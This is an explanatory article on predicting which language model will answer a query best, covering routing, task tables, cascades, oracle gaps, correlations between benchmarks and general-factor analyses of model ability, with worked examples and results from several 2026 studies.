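# Predicting which language model will answer best without running them all, and why model rankings change with the task

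## What is being predicted, and what a model ranking is

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to an input, such as a question or an instruction. According to IBM Research's *An air traffic controller for LLMs*, 141,000 of them were free to download from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2024. Model selection is the problem of deciding which one to use. When a program makes that decision separately for each input, the process is usually called LLM routing.

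The choice of model matters partly because prices differ so much. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. In November 2026 Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for its strongest generally available model, according to the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. A month earlier OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, listed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in its *Models* catalogue at $0.02 and $1. Anthropic's model therefore cost 400 times as much for input and 40 times as much for output. A higher price does not guarantee a better answer. Tariq and Guinan (2026), in *Routing Beyond Task Categories*, tested four models on 120 multiple-choice biology questions. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 got 76 right and cost $8.24 per thousand questions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna got 82 right and cost $0.79.

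One could run every model in the pool (the fixed set on offer) on every query (one input to a model) and keep the best answer, but this is expensive. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran fourteen models on the same 294 questions. One pass with all fourteen cost about $52, while the model with the best score cost $7.69 on its own. The user would also still have to work out which of the fourteen answers to each question to trust. These problems motivate pre-answer prediction, which estimates how good a model's output will be before the model has written any of it.

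### What counts as a good answer

*IntroLM* (2026) defines the prediction target as P(ℓ = 1 | x), where x is the query and ℓ is 1 if the model's output meets some quality criterion and 0 if it does not. The estimate may use only the query, and its meaning depends on the criterion.

The clearest criterion is a correct answer that a program can check. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a survey by Moslem and Kelleher (2026), lists accuracy on multiple-choice questions, exact matching for factual questions and test suites for code. Evaluators must still decide how to score refusals and answers that run past the length limit. Lee scored the same records under seven rules that differed in how they treated cut-off answers, unreadable answers and repeat runs, then applied the main rule separately to each of the test's three languages. Five different models came first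 across these ten rankings, and no winner led by more than 2.72 percentage points.

Many of the tasks people give models have no answer key. For a summary or a legal memo, an evaluator can show people two answers and record which they prefer, or ask another language model to grade one answer against a rubric (a checklist of what a good answer contains) or compare two. These measures can disagree. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work run by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, reports both the share of rubric items a model passes and an Elo rating, a chess-style rating that here combines the rubric results with head-to-head comparisons of analysis and presentation. In the figures Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.2, that model beat Claude Opus 5.5 on the rubric, 66.1% to 61.2%, but had a lower Elo rating, 1785 to 1800. So a forecast that Fable would do better on this benchmark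 would be right on one measure and wrong on the other.

A user may want to know what score a model will get or which model will do best. *Litmus (Re)Agent* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how models perform across languages, tests these two predictions separately. Overestimating every model's score by ten points makes every score prediction wrong but still puts the best model first. Estimates that are never more than five points off can put the wrong model first when the top two are less than ten points apart, as leading models usually are.

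### Four ways to choose

The simplest policy is to use one model for everything, and published rankings serve that policy. They order models by average score, so the order depends on which queries went into the average and how much each counted. The Intelligence Index, a widely cited ranking, is a weighted average over knowledge work, coding, science and a general category, at 25% each, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. For a programmer, this means three-quarters of the weight is on categories other than coding.

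A task table assigns one model to each task type, meaning a class of queries that need the same kind of work. Anthropic publishes one for its own models in *Choosing the right model*, which recommends, for example, Haiku 5.5 where speed and price matter most and Opus 5.5 for complex coding by autonomous agents. It also advises testing models on one's own prompts and data before choosing. A task table need not favour large models. *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026) reports that no model led on every task. Choosing by task meant an 81 GB model for one role, 17 GB models for two others, and a 9.6 GB model for looking up references. Some of those choices rest on thin evidence, since the figure-checking task had only five defects to find.

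A router is a program that picks one model from the pool for each query. It may use the text of the query and what it has learned from records of past answers. A task table is in effect a crude router that uses only the task type. Tariq and Guinan gave their routers the category of each question, but they point out that an application receiving unlabelled questions would need a way to assign categories. They did not estimate the cost of doing so.

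A cascade runs a cheap model first, checks its answer, and escalates to a stronger model if the answer looks inadequate. Tariq and Guinan tested one version that ran Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 first and switched to GPT-5.6 Luna whenever Haiku gave no usable answer. On 144 new questions, this raised the score from 85 to 92 and cost about 11% more than Haiku alone. The rule could not catch a wrong answer that looked like a proper one. Working systems often combine cascades with routers, but a cascade needs an answer to check and pays for a second one each time it escalates, whereas a single model, a task table or a router can settle the choice before any answer exists.

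### The results table and a small example

Comparing these policies requires a results table with one row per query and one column per model in the pool, where each cell holds that model's score on that query. Lee's table has 294 rows and 14 columns. In *Routeability Before Routing*, Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues (2026) work with 66 models and nearly 3,000 queries. They trace the setting to Rice, who in 1976 described the general problem of choosing among algorithms based on the features of each problem instance. They also warn that the analogy is imperfect, because scores for language models are coarse and include many ties.

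Suppose that three models, A, B and C, have each answered 50 coding questions and 50 legal questions, and that every answer is either right or wrong. The totals come out like this:

| | Coding (of 50) | Legal (of 50) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Model B | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Model C | 36 | 36 | 72 |
| Task table: A for coding, B for legal | 40 | 40 | 80 |

The best single model is the one with the highest average score when it handles every query. Here that is C, although it isn't the best at either task. A task table that sends coding to A and legal work to B scores 80, compared with C's 72. The only information it uses about a question is which task it belongs to.

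C's first place also depends on the piles being close to equal. If a share *w* of the queries is coding, A's expected accuracy is 0.6 + 0.2*w*, B's is 0.8 − 0.2*w*, and C's stays at 0.72. A overtakes C when coding makes up more than 60% of the queries, and B overtakes C when it makes up less than 40%. So three offices with the same models and scores could each have a different best single model.

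Now imagine a router that knows in hindsight which models answered each query correctly, and picks one of those whenever there is one. This is the oracle, and the oracle gap is its accuracy minus that of the best single model. The oracle fails only on questions that all three models miss, and the totals above do not reveal how many of those there are. On coding, A misses 10 questions, C misses 14 and B misses 20. Perhaps A's 10 are simply the hardest, and the other two miss them as well. Or perhaps the misses are scattered. Taking the legal questions to follow the same pattern, with B in A's place:

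| How the misses overlap | Questions all three miss | Oracle | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weaker models miss everything the task's best model misses | 20 | 80 | 8 |
| Misses fall independently of one another | about 2 | about 98 | about 26 |
| No question defeats all three | 0 | 100 | 28 |

The same averages are therefore compatible with an oracle that does no better than the task table and with one that gets every question right. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) expresses this as an identity in which the oracle gap equals the share of queries that the best single model gets wrong and at least one other model gets right. C misses 28 questions, so the gap cannot exceed 28.

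Real models seem to miss many of the same questions. Tariq and Guinan compared GPT-6 Astra with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on 40 biology questions. Each got 30 right, though Astra cost about six times as much. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared two or three, but they shared seven. The oracle would have scored 33, three more than either model.

All of these figures, including those for the best single model and the task table, are calculated in hindsight, because the same questions both choose the winners and score them. With 50 questions a side, a lead of 40 to 36 could easily be luck. Such a lead reversed in Tariq and Guinan's data, where GPT-5.6 Luna led Sonnet 5.5 by 82 to 76 on the first 120 questions but trailed it by 86 to 99 on 144 new questions from the same three tasks.

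### Rankings that change, and changes that someone can foresee

People who argue for choosing a model query by query tend to treat three claims as one: that model rankings change between tasks, that they change between queries, and that either change can be predicted.

Average scores are enough to show that model rankings change between tasks. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 small models of roughly the same size and found that models such as Intern-S1-mini and Qwen3-8B often led in mathematics, while Qwen-Coder and Fin-R1 led in code. In Anthropic's own comparison, Fable 5.2 leads on most benchmarks, but Gemini 4 Carbon beats it on a benchmark of business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%.

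Rankings can change between tasks without changing between queries of the same type. In the example, if the weaker models miss every question that the task's best model misses, the best model still changes from coding to legal work, but within coding no other model correctly answers a question that A misses. Models can also differ on individual queries while scoring nearly the same on each task. Astra and Gemini were one question apart on each of the two tasks in that 40-question set, so ranking them by task was of almost no use, but they disagreed on six individual questions.

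When answers are marked right or wrong, a ranking of models on a single query only separates those that got it right from those that did not. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Lu and colleagues found that 36 of their 66 models tied for the top score on the typical question, and that only 1.1% of questions had a single top-scoring model. Predicting the best model for a question with so many ties mostly means predicting which models to avoid.

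A router also has to predict which model will answer correctly. The two kinds of router that Tariq and Guinan tried on Astra and Gemini had six disagreements between the models to exploit. The best versions that used both models chose Gemini all six times and scored 30, the same as using Gemini throughout. Shihab and colleagues distinguish the gain an oracle would achieve, the largest gain possible for any router that sees a given piece of information beforehand, and the gain a trained router achieves on new questions, which can be negative. In the three-model example, if the router sees only the task label, the second amount is eight questions, however large the oracle gap may be. If it can read the whole question, that amount lies between eight and the oracle gap, but the totals aren't enough to determine where.

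Lu and colleagues found that the same simple router performed differently on two tasks with nearly equal oracle gaps. The oracle beat the best single model by 19.3 points on GPQA and by 20.0 points on Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The router, trained separately for each task, closed about 8% of the gap on Omni-MATH. That was a gain of some 1.4 points, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On GPQA the router did worse than always using the best single model, by about 13% of the gap. Lu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to scoring. Omni-MATH scores have five levels and produce fewer ties, so its records contain more information about which model suits which problem.

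## Correlations among published benchmark scores

Different benchmarks put models in similar orders. Their published scores are the best evidence that the same models rank near the top in coding, mathematics and general knowledge, in which case one ranking would serve most purposes and choosing by task would gain little. But many of these scores come from pools that mix old models with new ones and small with large, whereas a person choosing a model usually compares a few current ones.

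### How often two benchmarks disagree

A rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks order the same models. It is 1 when the orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, calculated it for every pair among 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. One paragraph of the write-up swaps these two figures and counts 15 benchmarks, but the order given here fits Epoch's remark that agreement across categories is nearly as high as agreement within them. A mathematics benchmark therefore tends to agree with a coding benchmark almost as well as with another mathematics benchmark, which is some evidence against the view that rankings follow the type of task.

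A correlation of 0.73 is easier to judge as a count of pairs. Suppose the scores on both benchmarks follow a bell curve, at least roughly. A rank correlation of ρ then corresponds to an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of

r = 2 sin(πρ/6),

which is about 0.746 when ρ is 0.73. The chance that two randomly chosen models come out in opposite orders on the two benchmarks is

1/2 − arcsin(r)/π,

or about 0.23. So 23 pairs of models in every 100 swap places between one benchmark and the next. The figure is about 20 for benchmarks in the same category and 25 for benchmarks in different ones. It would be 50 if the benchmarks had nothing to do with each other.

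Most swaps in rank are between models with similar scores. A standard deviation is the typical distance of a model's score from the average. On the same assumptions, a model that leads another by two standard deviations on the first benchmark trails it on the second only about 6% of the time, while a lead of a quarter of a standard deviation reverses about 42% of the time. The ranking is therefore useful for ruling out weak models but much less useful for ordering the leading ones.

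### Principal components and the general factor

Principal component analysis is the usual way to check whether a single quantity lies behind the agreement among all the benchmarks, which comparing them two at a time leaves open. It starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, usually rescaled so that every column has the same spread. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each component's share of the table's total variance indicates how much of the table it can reproduce.

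When the first component has a large share and positive weights on every benchmark, researchers say there is a general factor, meaning one underlying quantity that accounts for much of the variation in scores. The idea comes from intelligence testing, where Spearman proposed it in 1904. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's test scores. Krakauer found 90% for language models, using five benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, but only 19 models had scores on all five.

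Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used a larger sample of 156 models and ten benchmarks, with scores from Artificial Analysis. They applied factor analysis, a related method that separates the variation benchmarks share from the variation specific to each one, including measurement error. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and the loadings, which measure how strongly each benchmark depends on that factor, were all above 0.76.

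In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures a smaller share of the variance, about half. Its weights are all positive and fairly even. Among the most heavily weighted benchmarks, they range from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

Some of the distance between 50% and 90% comes from arithmetic. If every pair among K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

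(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

The share of variance that one factor explains depends on the number of benchmarks, so it is fairer to compare the correlations behind it. With an average correlation of 0.5, the share is 60% for five benchmarks but 52% for thirty, and five completely unrelated benchmarks would still give 20%. A share of 75% implies that two typical benchmarks correlate at about 0.75, close to Epoch AI's median of 0.73. Krakauer's 90% implies a correlation of nearly 0.88, which is unusually high, partly because of the models' release dates.

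### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the idea of a general factor to give each model a score. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks and estimates their relative difficulty from models tested on more than one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the technical background. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI likens the index to chess ratings, which can be given to both players and puzzles.

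Each model *m* has a capability C, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

What matters is ability minus difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast the score rises from there. Epoch AI's example uses WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ:

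| Model's capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 more on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI fits the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together, and publishes a 90% interval for each model. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

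The formula can predict a model's average score on a benchmark before anyone runs the model on it. Given an estimate of the model's capability from a few other benchmarks, the curve for this benchmark gives the expected average. The prediction is the same for every question in the benchmark.

The formula also assumes that the expected order of the models is the same on every benchmark, because each model has only one capability value and a higher value raises the expected score on all of them. If one model beats another on coding but loses to it on mathematics, the fitting procedure treats the reversal as noise. The index therefore isn't independent evidence that a fixed order exists. The evidence is how well the formula fits, and Epoch AI found that the predicted scores were close to the real ones. The index's rank correlations with its component benchmarks had a median of 0.90 but ranged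 from 0.46 to 0.96, so the general ranking is a poor guide to at least one of them.

Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low index value despite being very good in its own field. It also warns that developers can train towards particular benchmarks, which inflates the estimates for their models. Epoch AI sees some evidence that this is more common among open-weight models, which anyone can download. The index may therefore overstate their ability relative to proprietary models.

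### "Claudiness" and scores for single domains

Epoch AI used parallel analysis, which compares the size of each component with the sizes found in random data of the same shape. The first component was far above the random level, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

The second component has positive weights on benchmarks where a model acts on its own, such as operating a computer or doing office tasks in a simulated company, and negative weights on video understanding, visual reasoning and FrontierMath's hardest tier. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI. This pattern gave the component its nickname, "Claudiness".

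The borderline component came from one data set, but a similar pattern appears in Epoch AI's indexes for single domains. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these indexes keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimate each model's capability from one domain's benchmarks, such as those for mathematics. A model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude score above their general score in software engineering and below it in mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores. A developer's models can keep the same strengths for several generations, but a user can't assume that those strengths are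 permanent.

### Letting each subject have its own ability

A less restrictive approach gives a model several abilities and lets the data determine how far they differ. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, did this with the individual answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They treated its 56 subjects as separate domains. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

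1 / (1 + e^(−(aθ + d))),

where θ is the model's ability in that question's subject, d is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Each model has 56 values of θ instead of one C, so one model can lead in law and another in physics.

The general trait is the single set of model scores that lies closest, on average, to all 56 sets of subject scores. The estimation method then pulls the subject abilities towards that trait. This is useful because the subject tests range from 91 questions on college physics to 1,534 on professional law, and a short test gives little information on its own. But the method assumes that the subjects are alike, so raw accuracy is better evidence of whether they are.

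The correlation between models' raw accuracies on two subjects ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916. On the bell-curve assumption, about 13 in 100 pairs of models would rank in the opposite order on two subjects with the median correlation, and about 34 in 100 would do so on the two least correlated subjects.

This strongly supports a hierarchy, but only over a narrow range. The questions all have four options and test knowledge or reasoning that fits into one short answer. The models are also closely related. About 98% are community-made variants, many of them adapted or merged from a small set of original models, and half of those with a recorded size have around seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If a pool contains a strong original model and a weak one, with hundreds of variants of each, the first family will tend to outscore the second in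 every subject. The table therefore has thousands of rows but far fewer independent observations.

Near-duplicate models can't be the whole explanation, however. Ilić and Gignac (2024) reduced a set of 3,862 models from the same leaderboard to 591 by removing redundant ones, and still found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance.

### What the choice of models and benchmarks does to the result

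Models released years apart rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time-horizon benchmark, which measures how long a task models can complete and covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025. Any other benchmark that spans those years will also rank the newer model higher. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from METR's.

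A simple statistical model shows how large this effect could be. In it, each score is the sum of a general ability and an independent part specific to the benchmark, in proportions that make two benchmarks correlate at 0.746. If general ability varies half as much, as it might among language models released in a single year, and the benchmark-specific parts vary as much as before, the correlation falls to about 0.42. The two benchmarks then rank 36 in 100 pairs of models in opposite orders, up from 23.

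Krakauer found that release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores on each of the five benchmarks. After Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77% and the average correlation was 0.71, so most of the general factor remained. Some models are better than others of the same age on all five benchmarks, as one would expect when a developer releases large and small versions together.

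Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. The first component's share was 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer's explanation is that developers had begun to specialise, but seven models in each period are very small samples for showing a change. The sample also contains four models released after that, too few to test for a second factor.

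Krakauer's evidence that models gain one skill at the expense of another is weaker than the paper suggests. After removing the first component, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative, with an average of −0.24. But the component's weights are nearly equal, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's five adjusted scores must then add up to about zero, so when some are high, others must be low. This alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative, and they include competition mathematics with graduate science and school arithmetic with programming.

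Small samples also affect the rank correlations. Epoch AI required only five shared models for each pair of benchmarks. With five models, moving one up two places lowers a perfect correlation to 0.7, so a single unusual result can produce the median value.

Many scores are also missing. Developers rarely test new models on old benchmarks, and some models fell out of use before newer benchmarks existed. Only 42% of the cells in Krakauer's full table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks had a score, so the main analysis used only 19 models and five benchmarks. For its component analysis, Epoch AI kept models with at least eight scores and filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. That is a sensible way to complete a table, but it assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks have similar scores on others, which is what the analysis is supposed to test.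 It probably makes the first component look stronger than it is.

The number of factors also depends on these choices. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) analysed 60 models on 44 tasks and reported eight factors, including understanding long documents, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. Their tasks included summaries, dialogue and legal texts, and were more varied than the ten benchmarks in which Haznitrama and colleagues found one factor. Two question-answering benchmarks fell under different factors because one mainly tests physics derivations and the other mainly tests finding evidence. Two models only six points apart in a public rating based on human votes had clearly different profiles across the eight factors.

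They also used a looser rule for when to stop counting components. One of their two criteria keeps any component that accounts for more variance than a single benchmark would, while parallel analysis keeps only those that exceed what random data produce. The two rules conflict in a case from Krakauer with six benchmarks and nine models, where the second component had a size of 1.49, above the looser rule's threshold of 1 but below the 1.92 that random data can reach.

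The result of parallel analysis also depends on the number of models, because random data produce smaller components as that number grows. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, applied it to 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks and kept five factors. A result of "one factor" is the number of factors that a given set of models and benchmarks is large and varied enough to tell apart, not the number of abilities that models have. Maimon and colleagues likewise do not present their eight as the one correct division.

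### One ability, or many that developers raise together

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same correlations. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it gets a model that is better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Customers want all of them, so developers with enough money work on all of them at once and every score goes up.

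The difference matters most to someone whose task no benchmark covers. In the deep world, the top model on the general ranking is probably a good choice for that task too, whereas in the contingent world this holds only to the extent that the task resembles something the developers worked on. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding by autonomous agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It finds the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data more persuasive, though that spending could also produce general improvement.

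One way to test whether the general ranking reflects more than training for the benchmarks is to see if it holds on an unusual task that developers have not trained for. This is hard to do properly because outsiders do not know what is in the training data. Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close by adapting three psychological tests: pattern puzzles, a search game, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, as we would expect if the ranking does reflect more than such training. But scores on an image version of the pattern puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. Ten models are too few to settle much, but the results show that a ranking can hold for a group of unfamiliar tasks and fail for one of them.

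Kearns considers a third explanation, that the general factor mostly reflects model size. An ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Kearns then built a model in which size influences the factors directly, and transformed the scores so that the S-shaped relation between ability and score became a straight line. The dominant factor split into factors with 41%, 36% and 14%, and Kearns concluded that the single general factor was an illusion produced by scale.

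Kearns's own comparison undercuts that conclusion. A version with the transformed scores but without model size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so it was mainly the transformation that broke up the dominant factor. Adjusting for size lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Some of the agreement between tasks therefore comes from large models beating small ones, but most of it remains after the adjustment.

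Kearns also compared how well the accounts predicted scores. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated every model's abilities from the other 18, used the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out task to learn how those abilities related to it, and predicted the top 20%. Kearns's model had an average squared error of 1.16 on the transformed scale, against 1.47 for a method based on principal components. Its error was lower on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the gap in average error came from a single task. Both methods did more clearly better than predictions from the number of parameters alone, which had an average error of 3.56, so a model's scores on other tasks were a much better guide to its score on a new one than its size was.

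## Tests in which every model answers every question

Asking every model in a pool the same questions avoids the missing scores that weaken comparisons of published benchmarks. The results also show which questions each model got right. But running every model is expensive, so most of these studies are small. The ones described here cover four to twenty models, and some use only a few hundred questions, so luck has more effect on which model comes first.

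### Fourteen models, 294 questions, two runs

Lee asked each of fourteen models from seven developers 294 questions, 98 each in English, Korean and Hindi. The questions covered seven task types: general knowledge, school arithmetic, following instructions, extracting data from documents, calling software tools, recognising that no available tool fits, and coding. Each task type had 14 questions per language, and a program marked every answer right or wrong.

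Lee then ran the whole table again with the same settings, including a temperature of zero. At that temperature, a model should always choose its most probable next token and so repeat its answers, but 221 of the 4,116 marks (5.37%) changed, 115 from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right. Coding accounted for 73 of the changes and arithmetic for one. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had no changes, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32 among its 294 marks.

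This run-to-run variation affects single questions more than totals, because gains and losses mostly cancel. At a rate of 5.37%, about 16 of a model's 294 marks change. If each change is equally likely to go either way, the total typically moves by about four questions, or 1.4 percentage points. The observed changes were about that size. Claude Opus 5 rose from 249 to 252, and Claude Fable 5 fell from 249 to 244. Lee treats any accuracy difference of 5.37% or less as unresolved, which is a strict test for comparing two totals. The variation distorts the oracle's score more, because the oracle gets credit for every lucky success. The oracle scored 280 on the first run and 277 on the second, but 274 when a model had to answer a question correctly both times.

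These six of Lee's ten rankings include all five models that came first:

| Which answers count | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| First run | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, 249 of 294 | Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7 Plus, 248 of 294 |
| Second run | Claude Opus 5, 252 of 294 | Four models, 244 of 294 |
| Right in both runs | Claude Opus 5, 245 of 294 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 244 of 294 |
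| Right in both runs, leaving out answers that hit the length limit | Qwen3.7 Plus, 238 of 280 | Claude Opus 5, 245 of 291 |
| Right in both runs, leaving out unreadable answers | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 244 of 288 | Claude Opus 5, 245 of 293 |
| Right in both runs, English questions only | GPT-5.6 Sol, 82 of 98 | Claude Opus 5, 81 of 98 |

Leaving out answers that hit the length limit moves Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus up the ranking, because it had more of them than any other model. Counting them as failures makes sense for an application with a similar limit. Requiring a correct answer in both runs favours consistent models such as Gemini 3.7 Flash. Opus 5 was first or second in eight of the ten rankings, so there is much stronger evidence that it is one of the best models in the pool than that it is the best.

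### How much the task table gained

When an answer counted only if it was right in both runs, the oracle scored 274 and Opus 5 scored 245, a gap of 29 questions. Using the best model for each task type raised the score to 266, which closed 21 questions of the gap. Using the best model for each combination of task type and language raised it to 268. A router that reads each query could therefore gain only six more questions, fewer than run-to-run variation can account for.

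The task table that Lee adopted gave up a few of these gains, because Lee usually chose the cheaper model where an expensive model's lead did not hold in both runs. Choosing models by this table got 262 questions right for $3.33, while Opus 5 got 245 right for $7.69.

Lee chose this table and scored it on the same 294 questions, and notes that this makes the result optimistic. For a rough estimate of how optimistic, suppose all fourteen models had a true accuracy of 80% on every task type and missed different questions at random. The highest-scoring model on each task type would get about 4.4 more of its 42 questions right than its true accuracy predicts. A table that picked the highest scorer for each of the seven task types would therefore gain about 31 questions by luck, while the best single model over all 294 questions would gain about 12. The table would appear to be 19 questions better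 even though all the models were equally good. Real models miss many of the same questions (on 20 of Lee's 294, no model was right in both runs), which makes the effect smaller, but luck could still explain a good part of the 21-question advantage that Lee measured.

The table's cost saving is better supported than its accuracy gain, but the saving depends on what the table is compared with. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered only one fewer question correctly than Opus 5, and its list price per token was 15% of Opus 5's. Using Flash for every question would probably have saved most of the money without a task table. Nearly 88% of the table's cost came from a single entry, which sent Korean coding questions to Claude Fable 5. When Lee sent all coding questions to xAI's Grok 4.3 instead, the table cost $0.51 and scored 259, three fewer than before. That difference is well within run-to-run variation.

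Another limit is that the questions for each task type came from one source. The model chosen for coding in Lee's table did best on one coding benchmark, and a different model might have done best on another. Separating the effect of the task type from the effect of the source would take at least two sources for each task type.

### Cardiology and journal editing

Complete tables also exist for specialised work, where a general ranking might fail. *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,263 items built from the records of a Shanghai hospital and divided into 13 tasks, such as writing admission notes, planning treatment and reading electrocardiograms (ECGs). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the best average, 62.55 out of 100, and led six tasks. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B led four and Gemini 3.5 Flash led one. Grok 4.3 led two despite having the lowest average, while Gemini 3.1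 Pro had the second-best average without leading any task.

Some of these leads mean very little. One of Grok's two was in clinical ethics, where it answered 44 of 215 five-option questions correctly (20.47%). Guessing would get 43 right on average. On ECG reading, the top two models were 0.06 points apart. Li, Bian and colleagues ran each item once and had only average scores for each task, so they could not calculate how many of the other leads were larger than chance would produce. GPT-5.4 was among the top three on 11 of the 13 tasks, so a hospital that used it for everything would usually have had close to the best available model.

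For the open-ended tasks, the benchmark combines a general rating of clinical quality with the share of required points that the answer includes. On emergency treatment, the average rating was 86.80, but the answers included only 34.75% of the required points. Giving more weight to either score could also change which model leads.

*Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* makes a stronger case for choosing a model by task. It compared twenty models that a journal can run on its own workstation. An 81 GB model found 36 of 40 planted breaches of a journal's rules in a manuscript, and a 17 GB model found 33. The 17 GB model was the best at suggesting points for a peer review, while the 81 GB model came fifth of the 17 models ranked. Neither got any of four journal abbreviations right when looking them up in an online catalogue, but a 9.6 GB model that came tenth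 at finding rule breaches got all four right.

Four abbreviations make a very small test, but a score of four against none is more informative than 36 against 33 on a longer list, because it concerns whether a model can use the tool at all. Of the nine models that missed at least one abbreviation, three never used the catalogue, and six searched it but still gave wrong answers. An office could quickly find this out by trying a few lookups.

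The same study tested a short program with no language model. It found 31 of the 40 rule breaches in under a tenth of a second, including four that the 81 GB model missed. Together the program and the model found all 40. For some tasks, the best entry in a task table is ordinary software, with a language model for the rest.

### Leaders in English and in other languages

Lee found that Opus 5 led in Korean, GPT-5.6 Sol in English and Gemini 3.7 Flash in Hindi. But each led by only one question out of 98, and choosing a model by language alone raised the total by only three questions. The questions were the same in all three languages, and most of the Korean and Hindi versions were translated from English.

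*XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) tested models across languages on a much larger scale, with 153,875 questions in 122 languages, grouped into nine suites that each had their own kind of task. It covered eleven typed decision models, which return a probability for each answer an application allows, for example when sorting customer messages or flagging abuse. Because these models do not write free text, the results are only indirect evidence about general chatbots.

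The main score is Brier skill, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the right answer. A perfect model scores 1, and on most of the suites a model that spreads its probability evenly over the options scores 0. For each suite with the same questions in several languages, Šuppa and Kopčan checked whether the best model in English was also the best in the other languages. Another model beat it in 109 of 232 combinations of suite and language, and in 56 of these the difference was statistically significant. On Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, Microsoft's Decision-1 was best in English but scored significantly lower than another model in 37 of 105 other languages. In Burmese it scored 0.336, while a model called Jev scored 0.814.

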